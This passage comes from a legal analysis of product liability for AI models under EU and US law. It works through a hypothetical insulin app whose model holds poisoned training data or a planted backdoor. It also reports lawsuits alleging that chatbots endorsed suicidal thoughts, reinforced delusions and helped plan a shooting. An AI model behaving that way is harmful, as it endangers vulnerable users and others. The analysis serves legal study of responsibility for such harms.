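Bergkamp cites two judgments on infected blood in which courts divided on this point. In *A and Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood from a donor whose HIV infection was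 too recent for the tests to detect.

The developer would probably lose under the English approach. It might win under the Dutch approach, but it would have to prove that discovery was impossible, and a scan that found nothing would not be enough. The cryptographic proof helps only if it covers the kind of backdoor at issue, and it assumes that somebody else trained the model. A developer that hired a contractor might have discovered the tampering by supervising the training, even though it could not find the backdoor by inspecting the finished weights. The claimant therefore seems to have the better argument in most realistic cases, though the text of the Directive leaves room for the Dutch result.

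The defence may also weaken over time. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If researchers publish a reliable detection method in 2029 and the backdoor injures someone in 2030, the developer of a hosted model could hardly rely on what was unknown in 2027.

### Countries without the development risk defence

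Article 18 allows member states to keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, according to Reed Smith, while Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany's bill, which parliament has since passed, kept the defence except for products of genetic engineering.

This list is incomplete. Bergkamp, relying on a 1993 book, also names Luxembourg and Spain as countries that excluded the defence, although Spain's exclusion covers only medicines and food. Reed Smith found no public progress on a new law in either country by August 2026. Both countries must notify the European Commission by 9 December to keep their exclusions.

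A state can also introduce a new exclusion of the defence, but only for specific categories of product. It must show that the measure is proportionate and serves a public interest, then notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. Germany could try to do this for medical AI. Unless it succeeds, a developer could raise the defence against a patient in Berlin but not against a patient in Helsinki injured by the same backdoor.

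## When US courts treat an algorithm as a defective product

No federal law in the United States lists software as a product, so an insulin patient in Florida who relies on strict liability must first persuade a judge that the app is one. If the judge disagrees, the patient can still sue, but only for negligence. A patient in Germany largely avoids this problem under the Directive.

### State law and the Restatements

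Federal courts hear many product liability disputes because the injured person and the company come from different states, but the courts still apply state law. If the state's highest court has not decided a point, a federal judge has to predict how it would rule. That prediction does not bind the state's courts, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind another trial judge. The main rulings on chatbots and social media so far come from trial judges.

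The American Law Institute's Restatements give judges a common starting point, but they become law in a state only as far as the state adopts them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a chatbot case, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that Florida has adopted section 402A of the second Restatement. That section gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but does not define the term. The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, are also products under the third Restatement when the context of their distribution and use is similar enough to that of tangible personal property.

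Software usually counts as a product under this definition only if it is similar enough to a physical product. A claimant can point out that a company sells identical copies of an app to thousands of people who cannot inspect it, as it would a kettle. The company can answer that the app provides information or a service, which the law has traditionally treated differently from products.

### A mushroom book and a bail score

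The best-known case on whether information counts as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not strictly liable. It treated the physical book as a product but not the ideas in it, and worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The publisher was not negligent either, because it had no duty to check the author's facts.

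This is close to the reasoning in *KRONE*, the European case about horseradish, but the American judges made a remark that could help the insulin patient. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. They did not have to decide that point, so the remark is not binding.

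*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) was a lawsuit over an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. New Jersey judges use this score, which is based on nine facts about an arrested person, to estimate how likely that person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. In 2017 a court released a man facing a gun charge, and according to the lawsuit he murdered Christian Rodgers a few days later. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the score under the state's product liability statute.

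A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim. It reasoned that the foundation did not distribute the score commercially, and that the information and recommendations making up the score were not similar enough to tangible property. The court designated its opinion non-precedential, so later judges need not follow it.

The German firm sells its app, so the first reason would not protect it in an American court. The second reason might, because the app also turns a few facts about one person into a recommendation that someone can accept or reject. However, the bail score estimates a probability, so a person with a low score may still commit a crime even when the score works as intended. If the app recommends a dangerous insulin dose, it has clearly failed at its only function, which makes it more like the software that the *Winter* court had in mind.

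### Judging each feature separately

In 2023 two judges in California disagreed about whether social media platforms were products. Hundreds of young people and their families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the platforms were designed to addict children. The federal judge hearing *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* in the Northern District of California criticised both sides for an "all or nothing" approach. She examined the alleged defects one at a time, mostly under New York and Georgia law.

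The alleged defects included ineffective age checks, weak parental controls and an account deletion process that made Facebook and Instagram users click through about seven buttons. The judge allowed product liability claims over these features because they resembled physical property more than ideas. Parental controls, for example, are comparable to the childproof cap on a medicine bottle.

Other claims, including those over endless feeds and over recommending children's accounts to adults, failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law generally protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. It probably does not give chatbot developers the same protection, because a chatbot composes its own answers.

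A month earlier, a Los Angeles judge handling parallel cases in state court had dismissed the product liability claims because she did not consider the platforms to be products, but she let the families continue with negligence claims. Under the later ruling, the same app could be treated as partly a product.

### The ruling in *Garcia*

In *Garcia*, a federal judge applied the feature-by-feature approach to an AI chatbot. Character A.I. is an app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in 2023, when he was 14, and formed an intense attachment to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google, which she accused of supplying a component. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume Garcia's factual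 allegations were true.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. The judge acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they were divided over whether social media platforms are products. She found a closer precedent in a 2022 ruling by a Florida trial court. In that case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app was defective because it distracted the driver. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

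Some of Garcia's claims concerned the content of the conversations, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She accepted that the messages themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

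The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that the design is part of the developer's expression. The criticism is fair for some features, such as a chatbot typing "Uhm", which is both a design choice and content. It is less convincing for age checks, because a court can decide whether an app asks for proof of age without reading any conversations.

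Goldman also argued that a lack of age checks cannot be a defect because the US Constitution prohibits the government from requiring them online. A month after the ruling in *Garcia*, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The Constitution therefore no longer bars all such requirements, but the case was about sexual material, so it does not settle whether the government can require age checks for every chatbot.

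The distinction is hard to apply to contamination. Age checks and reporting buttons are separate from the model, but a wrong dose learned by the model appears only in its output. A lawyer for the insulin patient would therefore probably describe the defect as a failure to check the training data or to limit the dose, and treat the number on the screen as the result of that defect. The German firm would reply that the patient, like the readers of the mushroom book, was injured by information.

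### Chatbot output as speech

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. It applies to private lawsuits too, because a court that awards damages for speech uses government power to punish it. If a chatbot's answers were fully protected speech, many claims over them would fail even if the app counted as a product.

The company argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes, not that the chatbot has rights of its own. The judge agreed that the company could assert that right on users' behalf, but found that it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech because they communicate ideas. The Florida court said the company had to show how chatbots were similar to a protected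 medium, not just that they were similar.

The judge drew partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may be expressive when it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message, but asked whether the same holds when a platform's owners leave that decision to an AI tool. The judge thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the second case. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again.

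Goldman considers this plainly wrong, since speech is stringing words together, though he would accept a debate about who the speaker is. The objection is reasonable, and a higher court might have agreed, but none had the opportunity because the judge refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal before trial, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The ruling has still been influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents it as confirmation that courts are extending the design-centred approach from social media to standalone AI systems. However, the ruling came from one trial court and the case settled, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

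### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant who has shown that an app is a product must then show that it is defective. US courts use two main tests for defective design, and the choice between them varies by state.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed this test in 2015 and held that a claimant does not have to prove a safer design existed, although such evidence can help. An ordinary patient does not expect an insulin app to recommend an overdose, so the Florida patient would have a fairly simple argument.

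The risk-utility test asks whether the dangers of a design outweigh its benefits. In New York, a claimant generally has to show that the manufacturer could feasibly have made the product safer. Suppose an insulin app causes four serious injuries a year, at an average cost of $500,000 each. A dose limit would cost $300,000 a year to run and would prevent three of those injuries, avoiding $1.5 million of harm. This suggests that the app is defective without the limit. A court would also have to consider the limit's disadvantages, such as delays for patients who need an unusually large dose.

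California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. It allows the first only when everyday experience tells people how safely a product should perform. Jurors do not need an expert, for example, to know that a parked car should not explode. In technical cases, the risk-benefit test applies, and once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This considerably helps claimants against an AI company, which knows far more than they do about its model's costs and alternatives. It is debatable whether the public has settled expectations of chatbots, so a judge might well apply the risk-benefit test in a chatbot case.

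### What a safer model would look like

Claimants tend to look first at the software around a trained model, because the model has no single part that an expert can replace to show a jury an alternative design. With a ladder, an engineer can show the jury one with rubber feet next to one with metal feet.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, took this approach when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, OpenAI can hardly claim that it was technically impossible to block a conversation. It could still argue that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a crisis that develops over weeks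 of messages, and that a filter that ends conversations too readily might leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

An alternative design can also be a different version of the model. The claimant's expert might fine-tune the model on corrected examples and then give both versions the same questions. If the original gave a dangerous dose in 30 out of 100 trials and the corrected version did so in one, the expert would have good evidence that a safer design was feasible. The expert should also test other inputs, because training that corrects one answer can make others worse. Because many models give varying answers to the same question, such a test can show at most that the injury would have been much less likely.

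The safer alternative design generally must have been feasible when the company supplied the product. AI models improve quickly, so the existence of a much safer model in 2028 does not by itself prove that a 2026 model was defective. If a developer corrects its model after an accident, federal courts do not normally admit the correction as evidence of a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. They can admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. California's courts do not apply this restriction to strict liability claims.

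In a contamination case, the claimant might avoid having to show an alternative design by alleging a manufacturing defect. If the developer's own specification called for accurate medical records, a model trained on inaccurate ones arguably departs from it, much as a batch of medicine does when a factory uses a contaminated ingredient. The developer would answer that it intended to train on this exact dataset and did, so the choice of data was part of the design. The claimant's argument looks stronger when an outsider planted the documents, because no developer intends to include a backdoor.

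### What juries have decided

Very few cases about algorithms have reached a jury. One that did is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car went through an intersection at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

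The claims that went to the jury in August 2025 were product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. The claimants argued, among other things, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. A safer design was easy to describe, since Tesla could have limited the software to suitable roads without retraining any model.

The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that, because in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

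The driver admitted to looking for his phone, but the jury still held the car's manufacturer responsible for a third of the harm. A jury might similarly hold an insulin app's manufacturer partly responsible, even if the patient failed to question a strange dose. The case does not help decide whether a standalone chatbot is a product, because nobody disputed that the car was one.

The March 2026 verdict in the Los Angeles social media cases rested on negligence. The judge had already dismissed the product liability claims. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to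 Meta and 30% to YouTube, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

The verdict suggests that a plaintiff who loses the argument over product status can still win. The jurors considered much the same design choices as they would have in a product case, but K.G.M. had to show that the companies had acted unreasonably, and her lawyers could use the companies' internal documents to do so. The insulin patient might find no comparable evidence, because a developer that bought plausible records and tested its model in the usual way may not have been careless. If the contamination was accidental, the outcome could therefore depend on whether the patient can bring a product claim or has to prove negligence.

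In September 2026, social media companies and teenagers were arguing over what jurors in the next California trials should hear, including alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies have an interest in such evidence because it offers another explanation for a teenager's distress.

### The chatbot suits up to December 2026

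Lawyers who sue over chatbots usually claim both strict liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents' amended complaint alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories. If a judge rules that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue.

Similar suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve of them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The group's official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but this does not mean that the court considers ChatGPT a product, because coordination only puts related cases before the same judge.

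In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A state case concerns the killing of his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April the federal judge refused to pause the estate's case until the state case finished. Both suits include strict liability claims, but the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

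In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. In November lawyers sued Google on behalf of a 13-year-old girl who had used its Gemini chatbot on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, as well as one under a new California law on companion chatbots. California sued OpenAI for public nuisance the same month, but that is a public action outside product liability.

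In the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has directly disputed that ChatGPT is a product. The claimants allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. One of them, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In response to one of the suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

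In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

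OpenAI can cite older cases in support, such as *James v. Meow Media* (2002). In that case, which involved claims that video games, a film and websites had led a teenager to shoot his schoolmates, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in them were not products. If the Florida claimants object mainly to the information ChatGPT gave the gunman, their product claims look weak. They have a better chance if they focus on design, such as the lack of a system that recognises when a user is planning violence and ends the conversation.

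The *Garcia* ruling supports that second approach but does not bind the judge in these cases. Causation is also harder for these claimants to show than it was for Garcia, because someone else's deliberate crime came between the chatbot's answers and their injuries. The insulin patient would not have this difficulty, since the app's manufacturer expects customers to follow the recommended dose.

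## When US law reaches the supplier of a flawed component

If a Florida court treats the insulin app as a product, the patient can sue the German firm that sold it. The American developer supplied the model inside the app but sold nothing to the patient, so its liability depends on the component parts doctrine, the US rule that limits when the supplier of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product.

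### Defective parts and shared designs

Many courts follow section 5 of the third Restatement, which the Supreme Court of California quotes in full in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016). Under section 5, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

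Suppose a company makes brakes for light bicycles. If a badly cast brake snaps, the brake company is liable, no matter who built the bicycle. If a bicycle manufacturer fits a well-made brake to a cargo bicycle that is far too heavy for it, the manufacturer is liable and the brake company is not. But if the brake company's engineers helped design the cargo bicycle's braking system, both companies may be liable.

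The Restatement's commentary calls it unjust and inefficient to hold the supplier of a sound part liable only because another firm used it badly. Such liability would require the supplier to examine products it had no role in developing and learn enough to second-guess the firms that made them. California's courts apply the doctrine to negligence claims too, so a patient there could not avoid it by suing for negligence without arguing that software is a product.

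### Raw materials and expert buyers

A raw material can also be a component. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California quotes the Restatement's view that a basic material such as sand or gravel cannot have a defective design. A builder who picks the wrong sand for a bridge therefore cannot hold the quarry liable. But the supplier is liable for harm from "contaminated or otherwise defective" materials, such as salty sand that corrodes the bridge's steel. That rule would help the insulin patient if a court were willing to apply it to data.

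California also protects suppliers who sell in bulk to an expert buyer if the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer substantially changes it, and the supplier has only a limited role in making the finished product. In 1998 a California appeals court used this rule to protect a company that had supplied silicone for breast implants, even though it knew what the silicone was for.

Special Electric, the supplier in *Webb*, arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Johns-Manville's recipe for cement pipe did not include crocidolite, but traces got in because the company recycled scraps of its other products. William Webb handled the pipe in the 1970s as a warehouseman and truck driver. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

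A jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn of the danger and assigned 18% of the fault to it, 49% to Johns-Manville, and 33% to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court of California held that this was an error.

Special Electric had argued that an expert like Johns-Manville needed no warning. The court accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave warnings to its buyer, but only if the supplier warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on a warning, and whether the supplier could reach the users itself.

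Special Electric had not shown that it met this test. Witnesses disagreed about whether its bags had carried warnings. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but no evidence showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and one salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

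The chief justice agreed with the result but thought the test too lenient. She would have required a supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, because a warning costs so little. She added that information technology may now help suppliers identify and warn the users of their materials.

*Webb*'s focus on the specific danger matters most for AI. Any firm that builds on a foundation model knows that models make mistakes, but it may not know that the training data contained false insulin records. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) observes that each firm in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages. Even a very large integrator may therefore know less about a particular model's flaws than Johns-Manville knew about asbestos. The chief justice's remark about technology also fits AI, because the developer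 of a hosted model may be able to tell from an app's requests that they concern insulin.

In California, the duty to warn covers only risks that the supplier knew of or could have known of, given the science available. This limit could decide the insulin case. If the developer had no way of knowing that the records were wrong, the patient would have to argue that the model was defective in its manufacture or design.

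In *Ramos*, which the same court decided a month later, foundry worker Flavio Ramos alleged that fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand and limestone had scarred his lungs. The suppliers argued that the component parts doctrine protected them. The court disagreed because the materials themselves had allegedly injured him while he used them as the suppliers intended, and no finished product was involved. A patient who asks the developer's own chatbot about insulin is in a similar position. The developer could not blame an integrator, though the patient would still have to prove a defect or an inadequate warning.

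### Dangerous parts that somebody else adds

A firm may also sell a product that becomes dangerous only after the customer adds another company's part. *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) involved five companies that made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work properly, but the companies delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer and died. Their families sued the equipment makers, partly because the bankrupt asbestos makers could pay little.

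The U.S. Supreme Court chose among three rules that lower courts had used. One would have required a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee that people might use its product with a dangerous part. The Court thought this would burden manufacturers and give users too many warnings. Another, called the bare-metal defence, would have freed a manufacturer from liability if it did not supply or install the part, even if its product was useless without that part.

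The Court adopted a rule between these two. A manufacturer must warn if its product requires the part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The Court limited the rule to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors, but cited decisions from New York and Maryland that take a similar approach.

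Suppose the German firm sold its app without a model, and a clinic had to connect one before the app could recommend a dose. Under the rule in *DeVries*, the firm would have to warn about the danger of relying on such models for dosing, unless it had reason to believe users already understood the danger. The firm would have no such duty if the app worked without a model and the clinic connected one on its own initiative.

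The rule affects the developer less, because a foundation model works without an insulin app. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* cites the Restatement's general position that a supplier must warn about the risks of its own part but not those of products that contain it.

### The claim against Google in *Garcia*

The most detailed US ruling on a supplier of AI components concerns Google's role in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. His mother alleged that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character A.I. about a year later. In May 2023 Google agreed to provide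 the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a note it could convert into shares.

Google argued that it had not supplied any part of the app. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that publishing similar technology would not be enough to make it a supplier. The judge relied on an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name drug's label. That court held that the brand-name companies had not supplied a component merely because others used the same wording. By the same logic, a laboratory that publishes a paper on how to train a model does not become a component supplier when another company follows the method. Releasing the weights is different, because a product built on them contains the laboratory's own model.

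Sewell's mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and that the underlying model had been "invented and initially built at Google". The judge ruled that these allegations, if true, could make Google a component manufacturer.

The judge also found enough to suggest that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. According to the complaint, Character A.I. could not have existed as a product without Google's chips and cloud services. She contrasted this with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That supplier had not substantially participated in integrating the seats, since most parts are designed to work inside some finished product. The alleged defect in Character A.I. was that its model imitated people so well that Sewell read too much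 meaning into its output.

The part of the ruling about cloud services is the least convincing. A power company does not help design a bakery's bread by supplying the electricity to bake it. The chips did not make the characters behave like people, and the web version of the app had been running for months before the cloud partnership began. The $2.7 billion licensing deal that also brought both founders back to Google came in August 2024, about five months after Sewell died, so it could not show that Google had supplied the app he used.

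Sewell's mother brought a separate claim against Google for aiding and abetting, which requires proof that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing and gave it substantial assistance. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without knowing about it. The judge answered that a helper may still know the product is defective. She thought Google's internal research on LaMDA could show such knowledge, since employees had warned that users might read too much into what language models write.

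Google could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) against the claim that it assisted Character Technologies. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for aiding the terrorist group ISIS, which had used the same social media services as everybody else. The judge in *Garcia* considered Google's cloud services different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

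Goldman points out that the judge could not consider what either company had done about the dangers after 2021. Evidence that they had dealt with the employees' concerns might have defeated the allegation of knowledge. He also fears that the ruling could make any company that offers a model for integration strictly liable for whatever the finished product does. Developers might then stop supplying other firms and offer only their own products.

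The ruling does not go as far as he fears. Sewell's mother still had to prove a defect, and she alleged that the supplier was much more involved than a company that just sells access to a model. But a developer can be liable without such involvement if its model is itself defective, as suppliers of defective brakes and wheels have long been.

The judge ruled only on the allegations, and the case settled in January 2026 before a jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or known of a defect.

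### A chart publisher and the government's mistake

A firm can be liable for a flaw it inherited from further up the supply chain. The Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, designs many of the procedures pilots follow when approaching an airport, and the American company Jeppesen publishes them as charts. After a World Airways plane crashed near Cold Bay, Alaska, the airline and relatives of the dead sued the government and Jeppesen. A jury found against Jeppesen, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Brocklesby v. United States* (Beezer, 1985).

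Jeppesen objected that the procedure came from the government. The court held that the company could still be strictly liable because it had used the procedure to make and sell its own product. The German firm would have the same difficulty if it argued that its app faithfully displayed the model's recommendation.

Jeppesen itself was at fault in an earlier case over a Bonanza Air Lines crash. The numbers on its landing chart were correct, but the chart showed two views of the same approach at different scales without making the difference obvious. *Brocklesby* is the more useful case for AI because the error started with someone else.

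Jeppesen could check the data it received. The magazine Flying describes an error in an approach to Leesburg that stayed on the government's chart through four editions but never appeared on Jeppesen's, probably because of the company's review process. It also reports that Jeppesen disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of government data. An integrator can check less, because a foundation model comes with no list of the facts it has learned. That limitation would help the integrator against a negligence claim, but strict liability does not depend on how hard the error was to find.

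Charts are also an unusual kind of information. The judges in the mushroom book case regarded them as highly technical tools, more like a compass than a book about using one. An insulin app resembles a chart because the patient uses it to get a precise answer and acts on it at once.

*Brocklesby* did not settle who should ultimately bear the cost. In *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, Jeppesen relied on an agreement that the government would reimburse it for certain liabilities. Jeppesen blamed the government's procedure for the accident. The government replied that Jeppesen had left altitude restrictions off the chart, an omission that would rule out reimbursement under the agreement.

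### Whether a foundation model is defective in itself

In a claim under section 5, a small petrol engine is a better comparison for an AI model than sand, which a developer might choose because it is a basic material that other firms turn into countless products. Nobody designs sand, but the developer chooses the model's training data, decides how the model should respond to dangerous requests and tests it before release. An engine may end up in a lawnmower, a boat or a generator, and a court can still ask whether it was well made.

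Wang and colleagues offer developers a stronger argument. Liability usually depends on foreseeable harm, and a developer often cannot foresee how other firms will use its model. For similar reasons, courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned over the phone. But a model that recommends a dangerous insulin dose is malfunctioning, unlike a telephone used to plan a crime. Wang and colleagues do not think developers should escape responsibility, partly because developers keep access to core parts of their systems and can control what they release.

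The supplier's liability also depends on the type of flaw. A backdoor makes a model defective in nearly any product, because no buyer wants a model that an outsider can control. But if a developer discloses that its model gets one in ten medical questions wrong, and a firm builds a dosing app on it anyway, the model is as described and the firm has chosen an unsuitable component. *Webb* quotes the Restatement's rule that a supplier need not warn a sophisticated buyer about dangers that arise only because the component does not suit the buyer's special purpose.

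The case of contaminated medical records falls between these. The model's dose would be wrong in any app that used it, which suggests that the model itself is defective. As in the EU, the developer could answer that nobody should have built a dosing app on a general-purpose model, and the developer's documentation and advertising would again matter.

### Documentation and fine-tuning support

If the model is sound but unsuitable, the patient has to show that the developer substantially participated in the app's design. Developers vary in how much they help their customers, but nearly all publish instructions for sending requests to a model and list what it costs. The Restatement's commentary says that technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation, so ordinary documentation should not be enough.

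A standard fine-tuning service is harder to classify. If the German firm uploads its data and the developer's computers train the model automatically, the developer has supplied a tool but has made no decisions about the app. The case against the developer would be stronger if its engineers had selected the training examples, written the app's standing instructions and advised the firm that it did not need a dose limit. They would then have helped create the weakness that injured the patient.

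The judge in *Garcia* accepted less than this, since the complaint mentioned tailored computing services but no advice about safety. If other courts follow her, developers' contracts with large customers could become important evidence, because developers often give those customers dedicated engineers and computing capacity.

Under this rule, a developer that refuses to discuss its customers' products avoids this form of liability, even though its advice might have made those products safer.

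### Separating the part from the whole

Section 5 depends on a court being able to distinguish the component from the finished product. This is easy when an app sends questions to a hosted model and displays the answers, because an expert can ask the model the same questions without the app. It is much harder once another firm has fine-tuned the model. Wang and colleagues consider this the main problem with applying the doctrine to foundation models.

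Courts have dealt with some changes of this kind before. The second Restatement left open what should happen when a buyer processes a material before it reaches the consumer. It suggested that the answer would probably depend on whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger had shifted to the buyer. A firm that fine-tunes a model on medical data and tests it on patients' readings has probably taken on much of that responsibility. A firm that fine-tunes the model only for a friendlier tone has not, since the developer could hardly expect that firm to discover a wrong insulin dose.

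*Webb* also shows that a component can remain traceable after a lot of processing. The crocidolite reached the pipe only in recycled scraps of other products, much as a flaw can reach a new model through another model's answers. The court admitted that the evidence linking Special Electric's asbestos to Webb's illness could have been stronger, but it was enough for a jury. However, asbestos fibres remain the same mineral after recycling, and an expert can identify them under a microscope. No such test can identify a single false record in a model's weights, so an expert would have to compare how the original and fine-tuned models behave.

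*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a downstream firm removes a safeguard the developer built in, liability should shift from the developer towards the firm or user. This seems fair if the safeguard would have prevented the injury. The developer could reasonably blame the German firm if it had switched off a filter that blocked insulin questions, but switching off a filter for violent language would be irrelevant. The article also notes that it is difficult to prove each firm's share of responsibility when different firms supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it.

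### Vendors and discrimination

A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program has usually suffered no injury or property damage, so product liability offers little help. *Mobley v. Workday* suggests another way to hold the vendor liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and he alleges that the software screened him out because of his race, age and disability.

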